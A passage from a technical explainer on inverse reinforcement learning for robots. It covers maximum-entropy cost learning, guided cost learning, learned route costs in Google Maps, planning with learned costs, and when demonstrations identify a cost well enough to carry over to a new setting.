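Random dynamics cause a subtler problem. The 2008 paper multiplies $e^{-c}$ by the probability of each random outcome, on the assumption that randomness has little effect on behaviour. In effect, this treats the outcome as something the demonstrator can choose. Suppose one action costs 2 for certain, while another costs 0 or 10 with equal chances. The gamble costs 5 on average, but the formula gives it a weight of about $0.5$, against $e^{-2}\approx0.14$ for the certain action, and so predicts that the demonstrator will gamble 79% of the time. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2009) extended the approach to stochastic dynamics.

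### Looking only near the demonstration

Dynamic programming over a grid of states is impractical for a real seven-joint arm. The arm has 14 state variables, and dividing each into 50 values gives about $6\times10^{23}$ states. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) replaced the sum over trajectories with an approximation that uses only the shape of the cost around each demonstration.

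The approximation treats the cost near the demonstrated controls as a quadratic bowl, which makes $e^{-c}$ a bell curve, and the area under a bell curve has a simple formula. With a single unknown, if $g$ is the slope of the cost at the demonstration and $H$ is its curvature, then

$$\log P\approx-\frac{g^2}{2H}+\frac12\log H-\frac12\log 2\pi.$$

For a whole trajectory, $g$ becomes a vector and $H$ a matrix. The formula favours costs for which the demonstration lies close to a local minimum and the cost rises steeply around it.

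The point that stops between 0 and 1, with cost $ax^2+b(1-x)^2$, shows what the extra terms do. Its slope is $g=2ax-2b(1-x)$ and its curvature is $H=2(a+b)$. Inverse KKT makes $g$ small, and has to exclude $a=b=0$ by a separate rule. Here the logarithm excludes it, because $\log H$ falls to minus infinity as the weights approach zero. Suppose a demonstrator's stops average 0.25 and scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. The most likely weights are then $a=37.5$ and $b=12.5$. Their ratio is 3 to 1, as before, and their size now reflects the scatter. (A bigger scatter would make both weights smaller.)

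Since the method never compares the demonstration with distant alternatives, the demonstration only has to be *locally* optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it. Levine and Koltun's example is a driver who takes every turn perfectly but has picked a poor route across town. In their navigation test, their method learned a cost that led to the right behaviour from generated examples that were only locally optimal. The dynamic-programming version, run on a grid, did not, however many examples it had. On simulated arms with more than two links, the grid version was no longer feasible.

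They also recorded people driving a simulated car in different styles. A planner using the cost learned from an aggressive driver averaged 158.1 km/h, while the driver averaged 158.2 km/h in trials kept out of the training data. The speeds matched less closely for a tailgater, where the planner averaged 97.5 km/h and the person 115.3 km/h.

Because this method works locally, it gets less information from each demonstration. If the operator goes behind the chair because that is the best route overall, the method does not use the fact that she rejected the other routes. It also requires features with smooth derivatives and known, deterministic dynamics.

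### Sampling trajectories instead

If nobody can write down the dynamics, the robot can still move and record what happens. *Importance sampling* estimates $Z$ from such recordings. If a sampler produces trajectory $\xi_j$ with probability $q(\xi_j)$, then

$$Z\approx\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{e^{-c(\xi_j)}}{q(\xi_j)}.$$

Dividing by $q$ corrects for trajectories that the sampler produces too often.

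In the original two-route example, only the difference in cost matters, so let A cost 0 and B cost $\ln4$. The true sum is $1+0.25=1.25$. A sampler that picks A only 10% of the time estimates this correctly on average, but ten samples have a 35% chance of missing A, and the estimate is then 0.28. A sampler that picks A 80% of the time gives $1/0.8=1.25$ when it picks A and $0.25/0.2=1.25$ when it picks B, so a single sample gives the exact answer.

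The ideal sampler picks trajectories with probability proportional to $e^{-c}$, but building it requires the cost $c$ that we are trying to learn. One way around this is to alternate between improving the sampler and improving the cost estimate.

### Guided Cost Learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, made this alternation work on a real robot. Their loop is as follows:

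1. Start with a random controller, or with one that roughly follows the average demonstration.
2. Run the controller on the robot a few times and add the recorded trajectories to a pool.
3. Update the cost so that the demonstrations become cheaper and the pooled trajectories more expensive, with the likeliest of them (after the correction for $q$) counting most.
4. Fit simple linear models of the dynamics to the newest recordings, and use them to improve the controller a little under the updated cost.
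5. Repeat from step 2.

Unlike bilevel search, the loop improves the controller by only one small step at a time, and the samples used for each step also improve the estimate of $Z$. Limiting the step size keeps the controller from adapting too closely to an early cost that may be badly wrong.

The cost itself is a neural network instead of a weighted sum of hand-written features. The network turns the robot's state $x_t$ into a list of numbers $y_t$, and the cost at each step is

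$$c_\theta(x_t,u_t)=\|Ay_t+b\|^2+w_u\|u_t\|^2,$$

where the loop learns $A$, $b$ and the network, while $w_u$ is fixed. In the simulated tasks, these costs had between 3,000 and 16,000 parameters, far too many for a person to read as a statement of what the expert wanted.

A function this flexible can fit a few dozen demonstrations in many bad ways, so Finn and colleagues added two penalties (*regularisers*) during training. One discourages sudden changes in how fast the cost rises or falls along a trajectory, by penalising

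$$\big[(c_{t+1}-c_t)-(c_t-c_{t-1})\big]^2.$$

Under the smoothness penalty, costs of 10, 8 and 6 at successive steps incur no penalty, while 10, 9 and 3 incur a penalty of 25. The other penalty, on rising costs, is meant to make the cost fall steadily along each demonstration, since the expert is usually getting closer to finishing. The printed formula is more lenient and penalises only rises of more than one unit per step. In simulation, the smoothness penalty helped in every setting, and without it the arm failed to insert a peg into a hole. The penalty on rising costs helped in three of the four settings.

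In step 3, when the update used only a small batch of samples, Finn and colleagues also had to add demonstrations to the batch. Otherwise the update could keep lowering the cost of the demonstrations indefinitely, with no nearby samples to raise it again.

The physical tests used a PR2, a two-armed research robot. In one task it had to place a plate gently into a particular slot of a dish rack. Finn and colleagues had first tried writing a cost for this by hand, but the resulting motion was so aggressive that it cracked a plate. In the other task the robot had to pour almonds from one cup into another, using camera images to find the target cup. People gave 20 to 30 demonstrations per task by moving the arm themselves. Finn and colleagues compared their method with relative entropy IRL, an older method with a fixed sampler.

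| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning: controller from the loop | Guided cost learning: new controller trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, quadratic in the raw measurements | 0% | 0% | – |

For pouring, the percentages are the share of 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions. Each run needed roughly 75 to 130 robot trajectories.

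In the pouring task, the robot poured well at the new cup position when the loop ran there and the cost kept adapting. When Finn and colleagues froze the cost and trained a fresh controller on it, success fell by more than half. They explain that the learned costs describe the demonstrations only locally, and suggest keeping the controller and discarding the cost. This undermines the usual reason for learning a cost, which is to reuse it. Results were better on the dish task, but there the test slot lay between demonstrated slots.

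### Later methods with and without known dynamics

Many later methods still compare demonstrations with the robot's own trajectories but drop the probability model. They learn a reward that is high on the demonstrations and low on the robot's behaviour so far, while the robot learns to increase that reward. These *adversarial* methods can be unstable because the reward keeps changing as the robot learns, and they have often needed thousands of trials.

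*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) cut training time on a real robot arm to under 40 minutes. The demonstrations show the robot what happened but not the motor commands. As the robot practises, it learns a model of how its observations will change, and a planner uses this model to try out actions before the arm moves. At its best point in training, the robot completed a pick-and-place task in 82% of trials. Behaviour cloning succeeded in only 12%, although it had the motor commands, and reinforcement learning with hand-designed rewards and recorded commands succeeded in 0%. Without the planner, the robot's success rate fell to 16%.

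Han and colleagues chose the best point in training afterwards, using success rates that would not be available in normal use. At the end of training, the success rate for pick-and-place was 68%, still far ahead of cloning. The two methods were about level on placing a mug on a plate (35% against 34%), and cloning did better on pushing a block, by 94% to 62%. A person also had to reset the objects after each attempt, and the arm's workspace was restricted for safety. The evidence for learning a reward on a real robot without known dynamics is much better than it was in 2016, but it comes from short tabletop tasks.

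Engineers who have a model of the robot can learn a cost from far fewer trajectories. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, returned to a weighted sum of explicit features, partly so that people could interpret the result. Their method solves the forward problem with the current weights, treats the solution as a sample, and changes the weights to make the demonstration more probable relative to that sample. It accepts the change only if the next solution is closer to the demonstration in either features or cost, and otherwise tries a smaller step.

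These samples are informative because they show where the current cost is wrong. Early in training, for example, the planned path runs straight through an obstacle, which random variations on a good demonstration might never do. On a simulated seven-joint arm with four obstacles and 37 features, the method needed 14 sampled trajectories, while two older methods used 20 and 55. Under the true weights, the cost of the method's trajectory was 14% above the optimum.

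After Mehrdad and colleagues moved the goal and the obstacles, the learned trajectory had twice the optimal cost. However, the supposedly optimal trajectory hit the obstacles and the learned one did not, so the true weights were a poor standard in that setting. All the experiments were simulated and a solver produced the demonstrations, so the results give little evidence of how the method copes with human error.

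### When the errors are systematic

All the maximum-entropy methods assume that mistakes are random and become rarer as they become more costly, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose the expert who chooses between A and B weights length at 1 and risk at 0.9, so that B is slightly better for her (10.7 against 10.9). But she believes B's risk is 4, when it is actually 3. B then seems to cost 11.6, and she takes A on 67% of her trips. If we fit the model to these trips using the correct risks and a length weight fixed at 1, we get a risk weight of 1.35, which is 50% too high and ranks A above B. Recording more trips would make us more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

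If we knew about her mistake, we could put 4 into the calculation and get 0.9 back, but we cannot identify it from the recordings. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews the theoretical results on this problem, most of which are discouraging. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that we cannot, in general, infer both what people want and how they go wrong from behaviour alone, even if we prefer simpler explanations. An operator who always goes behind the chair may want to keep away from the person and be good at it, or she may want to get close and be hopeless at it, and the recordings would look the same in both cases.

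Skalse and Abate found in 2022 that the random-error model leads to the right behaviour in the limit only if the demonstrator takes the best actions more often than any others. This condition is fairly weak, which explains why the model often works on skilled drivers, but the expert with the wrong belief about B violates it. Hong and colleagues showed in 2023 that with continuous actions, even a tiny error in the model of the demonstrator can cause an enormous error in the inferred reward. This is a worst-case result, so it does not establish how often such errors occur.

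Schwarzer and colleagues propose collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is known and training a neural network to predict the reward from the behaviour. If an operator always stops 20 centimetres to the left of her target, a network trained on her behaviour with many known targets can learn to correct for the offset without anyone having to describe the mistake in advance.

They tested this on a simulated arm, with 1,280 training tasks, 100 demonstrations per task and 10,000 states per task labelled with their true reward. In one test, the demonstrator circled around the wrong place. An arm trained on the inferred reward still covered 93% of the distance to the real goal on average, compared with 96% for an arm trained on the true reward. In another, the demonstrator reached towards the place where an object should go without picking it up, and the figures were 82% and 90%. Arms trained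 with standard imitation methods ended up no closer to the goal than they started, or further away. But those methods were given only the misleading demonstrations, without the labelled rewards, so the comparison mainly shows how much the labels help.

The labels are also the main obstacle to using this with people. With 80 training tasks and 100 labelled states for each, the result fell from 93% to 50% for reaching and from 78% to 2% for picking and placing. Where the labelled states left gaps, the network sometimes predicted rewards that were too high, and the arm learned to exploit these errors. Programs generated all the demonstrations, and the simulator supplied the rewards. With human operators, someone would have to give them many tasks with stated goals and record how they went wrong, and the correction would hold only for people who make the same kinds of mistake.

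## How does a robot plan with the cost it has learned?

A learned cost only ranks trajectories, so the robot still needs a planner to find the one with the lowest cost in its current environment. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) states the assumption behind this approach, which is that planning with the expert's reward in a new environment would produce the behaviour we want there.

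### One planning cycle

For the arm carrying the tea, one cycle looks like this:

1. Sensors measure the arm's joint angles and speeds, and the positions of the person, the obstacles and the goal.
2. The software puts these positions into the features. The formula for the time near the person stays the same, but the person may now be sitting somewhere else.
3. The planner minimises the cost, using the learned weights, the arm's known dynamics and the hard constraints.
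4. The arm carries out the first part of the plan, often only a fraction of a second.
5. The cycle starts again from wherever the arm has ended up.

Control engineers call this *model predictive control* (MPC). Han, Bao and colleagues (2025) write in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* that the dominant approach for continuous tasks with many variables is to learn a reward first and then give it to MPC.

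The earlier example of a point that travels from 0 to 1 in two hops shows what carries over. The demonstrator stopped at 0.25, which gave weights of 3 and 1. If the goal moves to 2, the cost becomes $3x^2+(2-x)^2$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$6x-2(2-x)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=0.5.$$

A policy that had memorised the stop at 0.25 would incur a cost of 3.25, compared with the planner's 3. But a policy that had learned to stop a quarter of the way along would also stop at 0.5, so moving the goal doesn't distinguish it from the planner. If an obstacle now covers everything between 0.4 and 0.7, the quarter-way policy stops inside it. The planner compares the costs of the nearest free points, 3.04 at 0.4 and 3.16 at 0.7, and stops at 0.4, although no demonstration contained an obstacle.

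Replanning corrects for bumps and for small errors in the dynamics. However, the planner has to finish before the next cycle, so it usually plans only a short way ahead. A cost that made sense for a whole trip can then produce very bad plans. The tea cost increases with path length and with time near the person, so if the arm starts away from the person, the lowest-cost plan for the next second is to stay still. Engineers therefore add a *terminal cost*, an estimate of the lowest cost of finishing the task from the point where the plan ends. Han and colleagues learn this estimate along with the reward. In one simulated test, their planner planned at most 3 metres ahead on trips up to 15 times as long, so it depended heavily on that estimate.

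### Trajectory optimisation, and opening a door

Several methods can carry out step 3, and they differ in what properties the cost must have. *Trajectory optimisation* starts with a guess at the whole trajectory and improves it by following the gradient of the cost. It works well for robots with many joints because it doesn't require listing the possible states.

Gradient-based planning needs features that change smoothly. If the software checks the cup's position every 0.1 seconds, the measured time the cup spends within half a metre of the person changes in jumps of 0.1 seconds, and the gradient is zero between jumps. A smoother feature would be the square of how far the cup is inside the half-metre limit, added up over time. This is a different feature, so its weight would have to be learned from the demonstrations again.

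Englert and colleagues used trajectory optimisation to make a real PR2 robot open a door. An operator guided the robot's arm through the task twice, from different starting positions, including turning the handle. The state consisted of the arm's seven joint angles and the angle of the door, which the system tracked with a marker. From a larger set of candidates, inverse KKT picked out these features:

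- the gripper's position and orientation relative to the handle, before and after unlocking the door
- the gripper's orientation during the whole opening motion
- the final position of the door.

Contact between the gripper and the door was an equality constraint, and inequality constraints kept the rest of the robot's body clear.

With the learned weights, the planner produced motions for new starting positions of the robot and new final angles of the door. Englert and colleagues call this robust, but they show the results in pictures and videos and give no success rate. They also supplied a model of the door and the contact constraints, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from the learned weights. In a similar experiment, the robot closed all four drawers of a shelf after two demonstrations on two of them.

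### Graph search, and routes in Google Maps

*Dynamic programming* and related graph searches find the best of all possible routes. They don't need the cost's gradients, only a value for each step that they can add up. They are impractical when there are too many states, as in a fine grid for a seven-joint arm, but they work on a road network, where a driver has only a few choices at each junction.

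In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) used 110 million recorded trips to learn route costs for a road network with 200 million states. Their best model combined a neural network, which scored properties such as travel time, distance and road surface, with a separate weight for every road segment. It had 360 million parameters and took 1.4 years of GPU time to train, spread over many machines.

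Planning takes little computation. The system computes the reward for every road once and stores it, and a fast graph search then finds the best route for each request. A policy would be much less convenient, because the correct turn at a junction depends on the destination. The policy would need the destination as an extra input, and the system would have to run it at every step of every requested route, which Barnes and colleagues consider too slow for many online services.

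The baseline system takes the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. With the learned costs, the share of recorded car trips worldwide that the planner matched exactly rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a reported relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers in nine test cities, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a reported gain of 24.1%.

More than half of the improvement for cars seems to come from the weights for individual roads. In the nine test cities, the hand-tuned system matched 42.7% of car trips, the neural network alone matched 46.3%, and the network with the road weights matched 50.3%. In Nottingham, for example, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a weight that cancelled the mistake. Such a weight can't help on a new road. Models trained in one region also did worse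 in others. The results are strong evidence that learned costs can work at a very large scale, but weaker evidence that they transfer to new places.

The recorded trips also came from people who were using the app's navigation, so they may partly reflect routes that Google Maps had recommended. That would make an exact match an imperfect measure of what travellers want.

### Sampling many plans

A third kind of planner only needs to compute the cost of a candidate plan. A common version, *model predictive path integral control* (MPPI), draws many random sequences of controls, predicts the resulting trajectories with a model of the dynamics, and averages the sequences with weights proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}/\lambda}$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the average favours low-cost plans.

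Suppose a car samples three plans that begin by steering 10° left, straight ahead and 20° right, with costs of 10, 11 and 14. With $\lambda=1$, the plans get weights of about 72%, 27% and 1%, and the car steers at their weighted average, about 7° left. If there is an obstacle straight ahead and the plans that pass it on the left and on the right have the same cost, their average may run into it. Planners reduce this risk by repeating the sampling in a narrower range around the best plans.

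| Planner | What it needs from the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory optimisation | Gradients, and so smooth features | Finds the best plan only near its starting guess |
| Sampling | Quick evaluation of many candidates | Can miss good plans that it never samples |
| Dynamic programming or graph search | A cost that adds up step by step over a manageable number of states | The number of states grows exponentially with the number of joints |

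### Starting in the wrong place

The obstacle between 0.4 and 0.7 also shows how a local optimiser can fail. If its first guess is the halfway point, 1.0, the gradient moves that guess left until it reaches the obstacle at 0.7. Any small change from there either raises the cost or enters the obstacle, so the optimiser stops there and misses the better solution at 0.4, on the other side of the obstacle.

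*Layered Hybrid Inverse Optimal Control for Learning Robot Manipulation from Demonstration* (Byravan, Montfort and colleagues, 2014) points out that this is a particular problem for costs learned only from the neighbourhood of a demonstration, as in Levine and Koltun's method. If the optimiser starts from the demonstrated motion, it reproduces that motion, but in a new scene there is no demonstration to start from. The optimiser may then find the best version of the wrong kind of motion, such as reaching for an object from the left when people always reached from the right.

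Their solution is to let a graph search choose the starting guess:

1. Scatter 210,000 arm positions around the straight line from start to goal, and link each to its 15 nearest neighbours.
2. Use a cost learned from the demonstrations to find the cheapest path through this graph.
3. Smooth the path with a second cost, also learned from the demonstrations.

Byravan and colleagues tested this on a simulated seven-joint arm, using demonstrations from four people. When the task was to approach an object from a particular side, the method succeeded in 86–96% of scenes. It did worse at carrying a can of liquid without tilting it too far, succeeding in 66% of scenes from held-out demonstrations and 58% of random ones. They suggest that the graph was too sparse to represent small changes in tilt. Without smoothing, success on the held-out scenes fell from 66% to 45%. They didn't test an optimiser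 with an ordinary starting guess, so the results show that the solution often works, but not how often the problem occurs.

Badly balanced weights can also trap a planned trajectory before it reaches the goal. In a simulation with four obstacles, Mehrdad and colleagues found that an older learning method had put far too much weight on avoiding obstacles, and every planned trajectory that started behind the obstacles got stuck there.

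### Planning into gaps in the data

A better search doesn't help if the learned cost is wrong, and it can make the plan worse. A planner searches for the lowest cost, so it also finds places where the learned cost is too low by mistake. These mistakes are likely to be largest where there were no demonstrations.

Suppose there are 100 routes similar to the demonstrations, each with a true cost of 10, and the learned costs have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. There are also 1,000 unfamiliar routes with a true cost of 12 and errors with a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest learned cost will be about 8.7 among the familiar routes and about 5.5 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner will almost always take an unfamiliar route, even though all of them are worse. With 10,000 unfamiliar routes, their lowest learned cost would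 be about 4.3.

Maximum-entropy methods can have this problem because they usually compare the demonstration with a limited sample of trajectories. Mehrdad and colleagues note that a trajectory outside the sample can have a higher probability, and therefore a lower cost, than the demonstration. Their method and guided cost learning both correct such mistakes by adding the robot's own trajectories to the sample, but only in the settings where the robot trained, so the learned cost may have new mistakes at a new table.

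Designers can also restrict the planner, for example by keeping it inside a set of states that another method has learned to treat as safe. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, make the planner search only for corrections to the plan of a cloned policy. They also train five networks to estimate the terminal value, and lower the estimate when the networks disagree. To test whether a larger search would exploit errors in the learned reward, they gave the planner eight times as many candidate plans as in training, and performance didn't fall. This is encouraging, but they ran the test on the tasks the system had trained on, where such errors should be smallest.

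### Is a planner better than a directly learned policy?

Han and colleagues tested the same learned reward with and without a planner on a small radio-controlled car. The car had to follow a track after a single demonstration, which recorded its position and velocity but not the driver's commands. All training took place in simulation.

| Method | Mean distance from the demonstrated path (m) | Largest distance (m) | Speed (m/s) |
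|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the learned reward | 0.56 | 1.29 | 0.37 |
| Same reward, with a planner added afterwards | 0.37 | 1.28 | 0.30 |
| Reward learned with the planner in the loop | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The demonstration averaged 1.0 m/s, and the figures come from the best five laps. Adding a planner reduced the mean error by about a third, but using the planner during training as well brought a bigger improvement. This fits the almond-pouring results, where a learned cost worked much better with the controller trained with it than with a new one. The policy was a weak baseline, though, because its training hadn't reliably converged even in simulation.

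A simulated driving task gave a clearer test of new situations. The four demonstrations started within about a metre of one point, but Han and colleagues then placed the vehicle anywhere in a 40-by-40-metre square, facing a random direction. The planner reached the goal from far more of these positions than the policy did. A second, cloned policy had access to the expert's actions but behaved unpredictably. Under the two policies, many vehicles that started near the demonstrated route never left the area, often just because they had started facing away from the goal. With a learned model of the dynamics, the planner took longer routes from distant positions, but most vehicles still headed for the goal.

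Jain and colleagues compared planning against a diffusion policy, a stronger kind of cloned policy, on 12 simulated tasks such as opening a door and stacking objects. Their system learns a reward and a model of the dynamics, and uses them to correct the diffusion policy's plans. It outperformed the policy alone on every task, at every amount of demonstration data they tried. The policy alone improved with more demonstrations up to about 100, but even with 200, roughly ten times as many as the planning system had, it performed worse.

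The comparison was uneven because the planning system also practised in the simulator and the cloned policy didn't. But practice alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. A method that used a learned reward to update the policy directly, without planning, did worse than the planning system even with five times as much practice. Since the planner builds on a cloned policy, the results support adding a planner to a policy more than replacing the policy with a planner.

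*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, argues that when imitation fails, engineers should look for causes such as poor data coverage and differences between training and use, rather than blame supervised learning itself. The plateau at 100 demonstrations is consistent with this, because the extra demonstrations were of the same task. The survey also reports advice to collect data under new conditions once repetition stops helping. A policy trained on enough different tables might handle a new one without any planning, but someone would have to demonstrate the task on all those tables.

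A policy trained to imitate an MPC controller is also often much faster than the controller, and takes the same time at every step, according to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026). The speed difference depends on the planner's settings. Han and colleagues found their method about 10% faster than the policy-based one in one configuration and about 10% slower in another.

Engineers can combine planning with a learned policy by training the policy on good actions that a planner has worked out in advance. Jain and colleagues do this periodically during training and find that it improves performance. The planner replaces the human teacher in DAgger, since it can compute an action for any state the policy reaches, but its actions are only as good as the learned reward.

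## When do demonstrations determine the cost well enough for a new setting?

A planner needs one set of weights, but many sets often fit the same demonstrations. The driver who chose between route A (length 10, risk 1) and route B (length 8, risk 3) took A on 80% of her trips. Under the maximum-entropy model, this fixes the risk weight minus the length weight at about 0.69 but doesn't determine either weight on its own. Weights of 0.1 for length and 0.79 for risk therefore fit her trips as well as weights of 1 and 1.69.

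Suppose she now has to choose between route C (length 12, risk 1) and route D (length 8, risk 3). With the first pair of weights, the model predicts that she takes C about 77% of the time. With the second pair, it predicts about 35%. The reason is visible in the difference between the two costs:

$$c(D)-c(C)=2(w_{\text{risk}}-w_{\text{length}})-2w_{\text{length}}\approx1.39-2w_{\text{length}}.$$

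The old trips determine the first term but not the second. Another thousand trips on A and B would make the estimate of 1.39 more precise but leave the length weight as uncertain as before.

### Ambiguity that makes no difference

A cost function is *identifiable* if the demonstrations determine it up to changes that don't affect behaviour. Two such changes are multiplying the cost by a positive number and adding the same constant to every trajectory's cost. Neither changes which trajectory has the lowest cost, so an expert who always takes the lowest-cost trajectory would behave the same with or without them in any setting.

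Scale does matter for a maximum-entropy demonstrator, because doubling the weights makes her choices more consistent. The recordings determine the scale only if the analyst already knows how random her choices are, since large weights with a lot of randomness produce the same behaviour as small weights with little. A constant added to every *step* is harmless only if all trajectories have the same number of steps or go on forever. If the trip ends at the goal, an extra cost of 1 per step favours trips with fewer steps.

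### Features that never vary, or vary together

If neither A nor B has a toll, every toll weight fits the driver's trips equally well, so the trips give no basis for choosing a toll weight when planning on a network with toll roads. How well demonstrations determine the cost depends on the options available as well as the choices made. The tea-carrying operator's detour gave a lower bound on the weight for time near the person only because she could have gone straight past, and it was consistent with either a high weight or a strict rule.

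The other problem is that choices between routes A and B can't show whether both weights should be higher or lower by the same amount. Switching from A to B shortens the trip by 2 and raises the risk by 2, so length plus risk is 11 on both routes. Adding 0.9 to both weights therefore adds 9.9 to both costs and leaves the difference between them unchanged. The same change adds 11.7 to the cost of C and 9.9 to the cost of D, so the prediction shifts towards D. Joint speed and jerk led to the same problem in Bečanović and colleagues' simulated arm.

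### Costs reshaped by a potential

The remaining source of ambiguity is terms that add the same total to every route between the same two points. Suppose the driver's cost includes a term that adds 1 for every metre she climbs and subtracts 1 for every metre she descends. All routes between the same two points have the same net climb, so we can't tell from her choices whether her cost contains this term.

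Altitude is a *potential function* $\Phi$, which assigns a number to each state. Reshaping a cost with it means adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the cost of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor on future costs. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every Markov decision process. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) builds on this result. The climbing charge therefore leaves the optimal routes unchanged on a new road map too, provided that it still depends on the actual change in altitude.

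An added potential stops being harmless when the learned cost attaches it to an action. Suppose the left road at a fork leads to a hill village and the right road leads to a valley village. The left road costs 1, the right road costs 3, and the road from each village to the goal costs 1. The learned cost is instead 6 for turning left and −4 for the road from the hill village to the goal, which is equivalent to adding a potential of 5 at that village. A landslide then diverts the left road to the valley village.

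| First turn | True total, before and after | Learned total before the landslide | Learned total after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 + 1 = 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| Right | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |

Before the landslide, the learned cost fits any number of recordings perfectly. Afterwards, the planner's route uphill still incurs the learned penalty for climbing but no longer receives the reduction that offset it, so the planner turns right and takes a route with twice the cost.

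The same thing happens in linear-quadratic problems, with more serious consequences. For the system $\dot x=x+u$, the costs $3x^2+u^2$ and $(u+3x)^2$ both make the controller $u=-3x$ optimal. The second cost is a reshaped version of the first, because

$$(u+3x)^2=3x^2+u^2+6x(x+u),$$

and $x+u$ is $\dot x$, so the last term is the rate at which the potential $3x^2$ changes.

If the motor has only 30% of its original strength, the dynamics become $\dot x=x+0.3u$. Under the first cost, the optimal gain is now about 7.1, which brings $x$ back to zero. Under the second cost, the optimal gain is still 3, and $x$ grows without limit by about 10% per unit of time while the cost stays at zero. The gains differ because the last term of the second cost no longer matches the change in the potential.

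### What a second expert adds

Most theorems about identifiability assume an *entropy-regularised* expert, who gets a bonus for keeping her choices random. When each action has only one possible outcome, she behaves like the maximum-entropy demonstrator. Assuming an entropy-regularised expert makes the inverse problem easier, because the exact probability of each choice gives information about her reward. A perfect optimiser reveals only which action is best, and Cao and colleagues note that we can infer very little about her reward from this.

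Let $\pi(a|s)$ be the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\lambda$ measure how random she is. Cao and colleagues proved that even perfect knowledge of $\pi$ leaves one free number per state. Written as a cost, their result is

$$c(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-\lambda\log\pi(a|s).$$

For any choice of the numbers $V(s)$, the formula gives a cost for which $\pi$ is optimal. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 unknown costs, but the policy supplies only 40 independent numbers because the five probabilities in each state must add up to one. The 10 missing numbers are the values of $V$. Changing them adds a potential-based shaping term to the cost, and this term is computed with the dynamics of the observed environment.

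The underlying difficulty is that each choice depends on a mixture of the immediate cost and later costs. A second expert with the same cost and a different discount factor can separate them. Suppose an action saves an amount $i$ now and $l$ one step later, after which the task ends. A patient expert with $\gamma=0.95$ chooses as if the action saved 0.9 in total, and an impatient one with $\gamma=0.25$ chooses as if it lost her 0.5. Then

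$$i+0.95\,l=0.9,\qquad i+0.25\,l=-0.5,$$

so the action costs 1 now and saves 2 later. Cao and colleagues ran a larger version with the same two discount factors, using 10 states, 5 actions and a random reward. From the patient expert alone, they learned a reward that reproduced her policy closely but differed from the true one. From both experts, they recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

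Demonstrations under different dynamics can also rule out a wrong cost. After the landslide, the driver still turns left, which the learned cost doesn't predict. This fails only if some reshaped cost fits her behaviour in both environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the condition. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same reshaped reward, demonstrations from both environments can't distinguish it from the true reward.

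*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test a computer can run. The test uses a matrix built from the two sets of dynamics and discount factors, with two columns for each of the $n$ states. The experts identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank $2n-1$. In 100 random environments with 18 states, the rank was always the required 35. It was also high enough for two versions of a 100-state grid that differed only in how often a move went astray.

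One expert can be enough if the cost depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition, which requires actions that lead to sufficiently varied next states. Their equations can also partly check the state-only assumption, because most policies are not consistent with any such cost. In their one-dimensional linear-quadratic problem, one expert leaves two numbers undetermined besides the constant, and a second expert with a different discount factor always determines both.

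A deadline can also supply the missing variation. In *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics*, Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026) study a linear system whose dynamics and quadratic cost are both unknown. With a constant gain of 3, so that $u=-3x$, the systems $\dot x=x+u$ and $\dot x=4x+2u$ both follow $\dot x=-2x$. But the optimal gain usually changes as the deadline approaches. If it falls to 1, $x$ stays constant in the first system and grows in the second. They prove that enough variation in the gain, together with varied starting states and a further condition on the cost, determines the dynamics and the cost up to scale. They assume that the penalty on the final state is a known multiple of the running penalty. Their error bounds grow rapidly as the gain approaches a constant.

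### Transfer without full identification

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to determine the cost if the environment has an *exogenous* variable, one that changes independently of the other variables and of what the expert does, such as the weather. For example, suppose the cost function adds 3 for each rainy hour. Drivers can't stop the rain, so this term never affects their choices. A planner in a new town can't stop the rain either, so it doesn't need the term.

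A reward can therefore be good enough for a particular new environment without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues show that this happens exactly when an expert in the new environment would add no information about the reward. They tested this on a windy grid with 400 states. After four experts had acted under different wind patterns, further experts added no information. The reward still wasn't fully identified, but planning with the recovered reward gave the optimal policy for a wind pattern none of the experts had faced.

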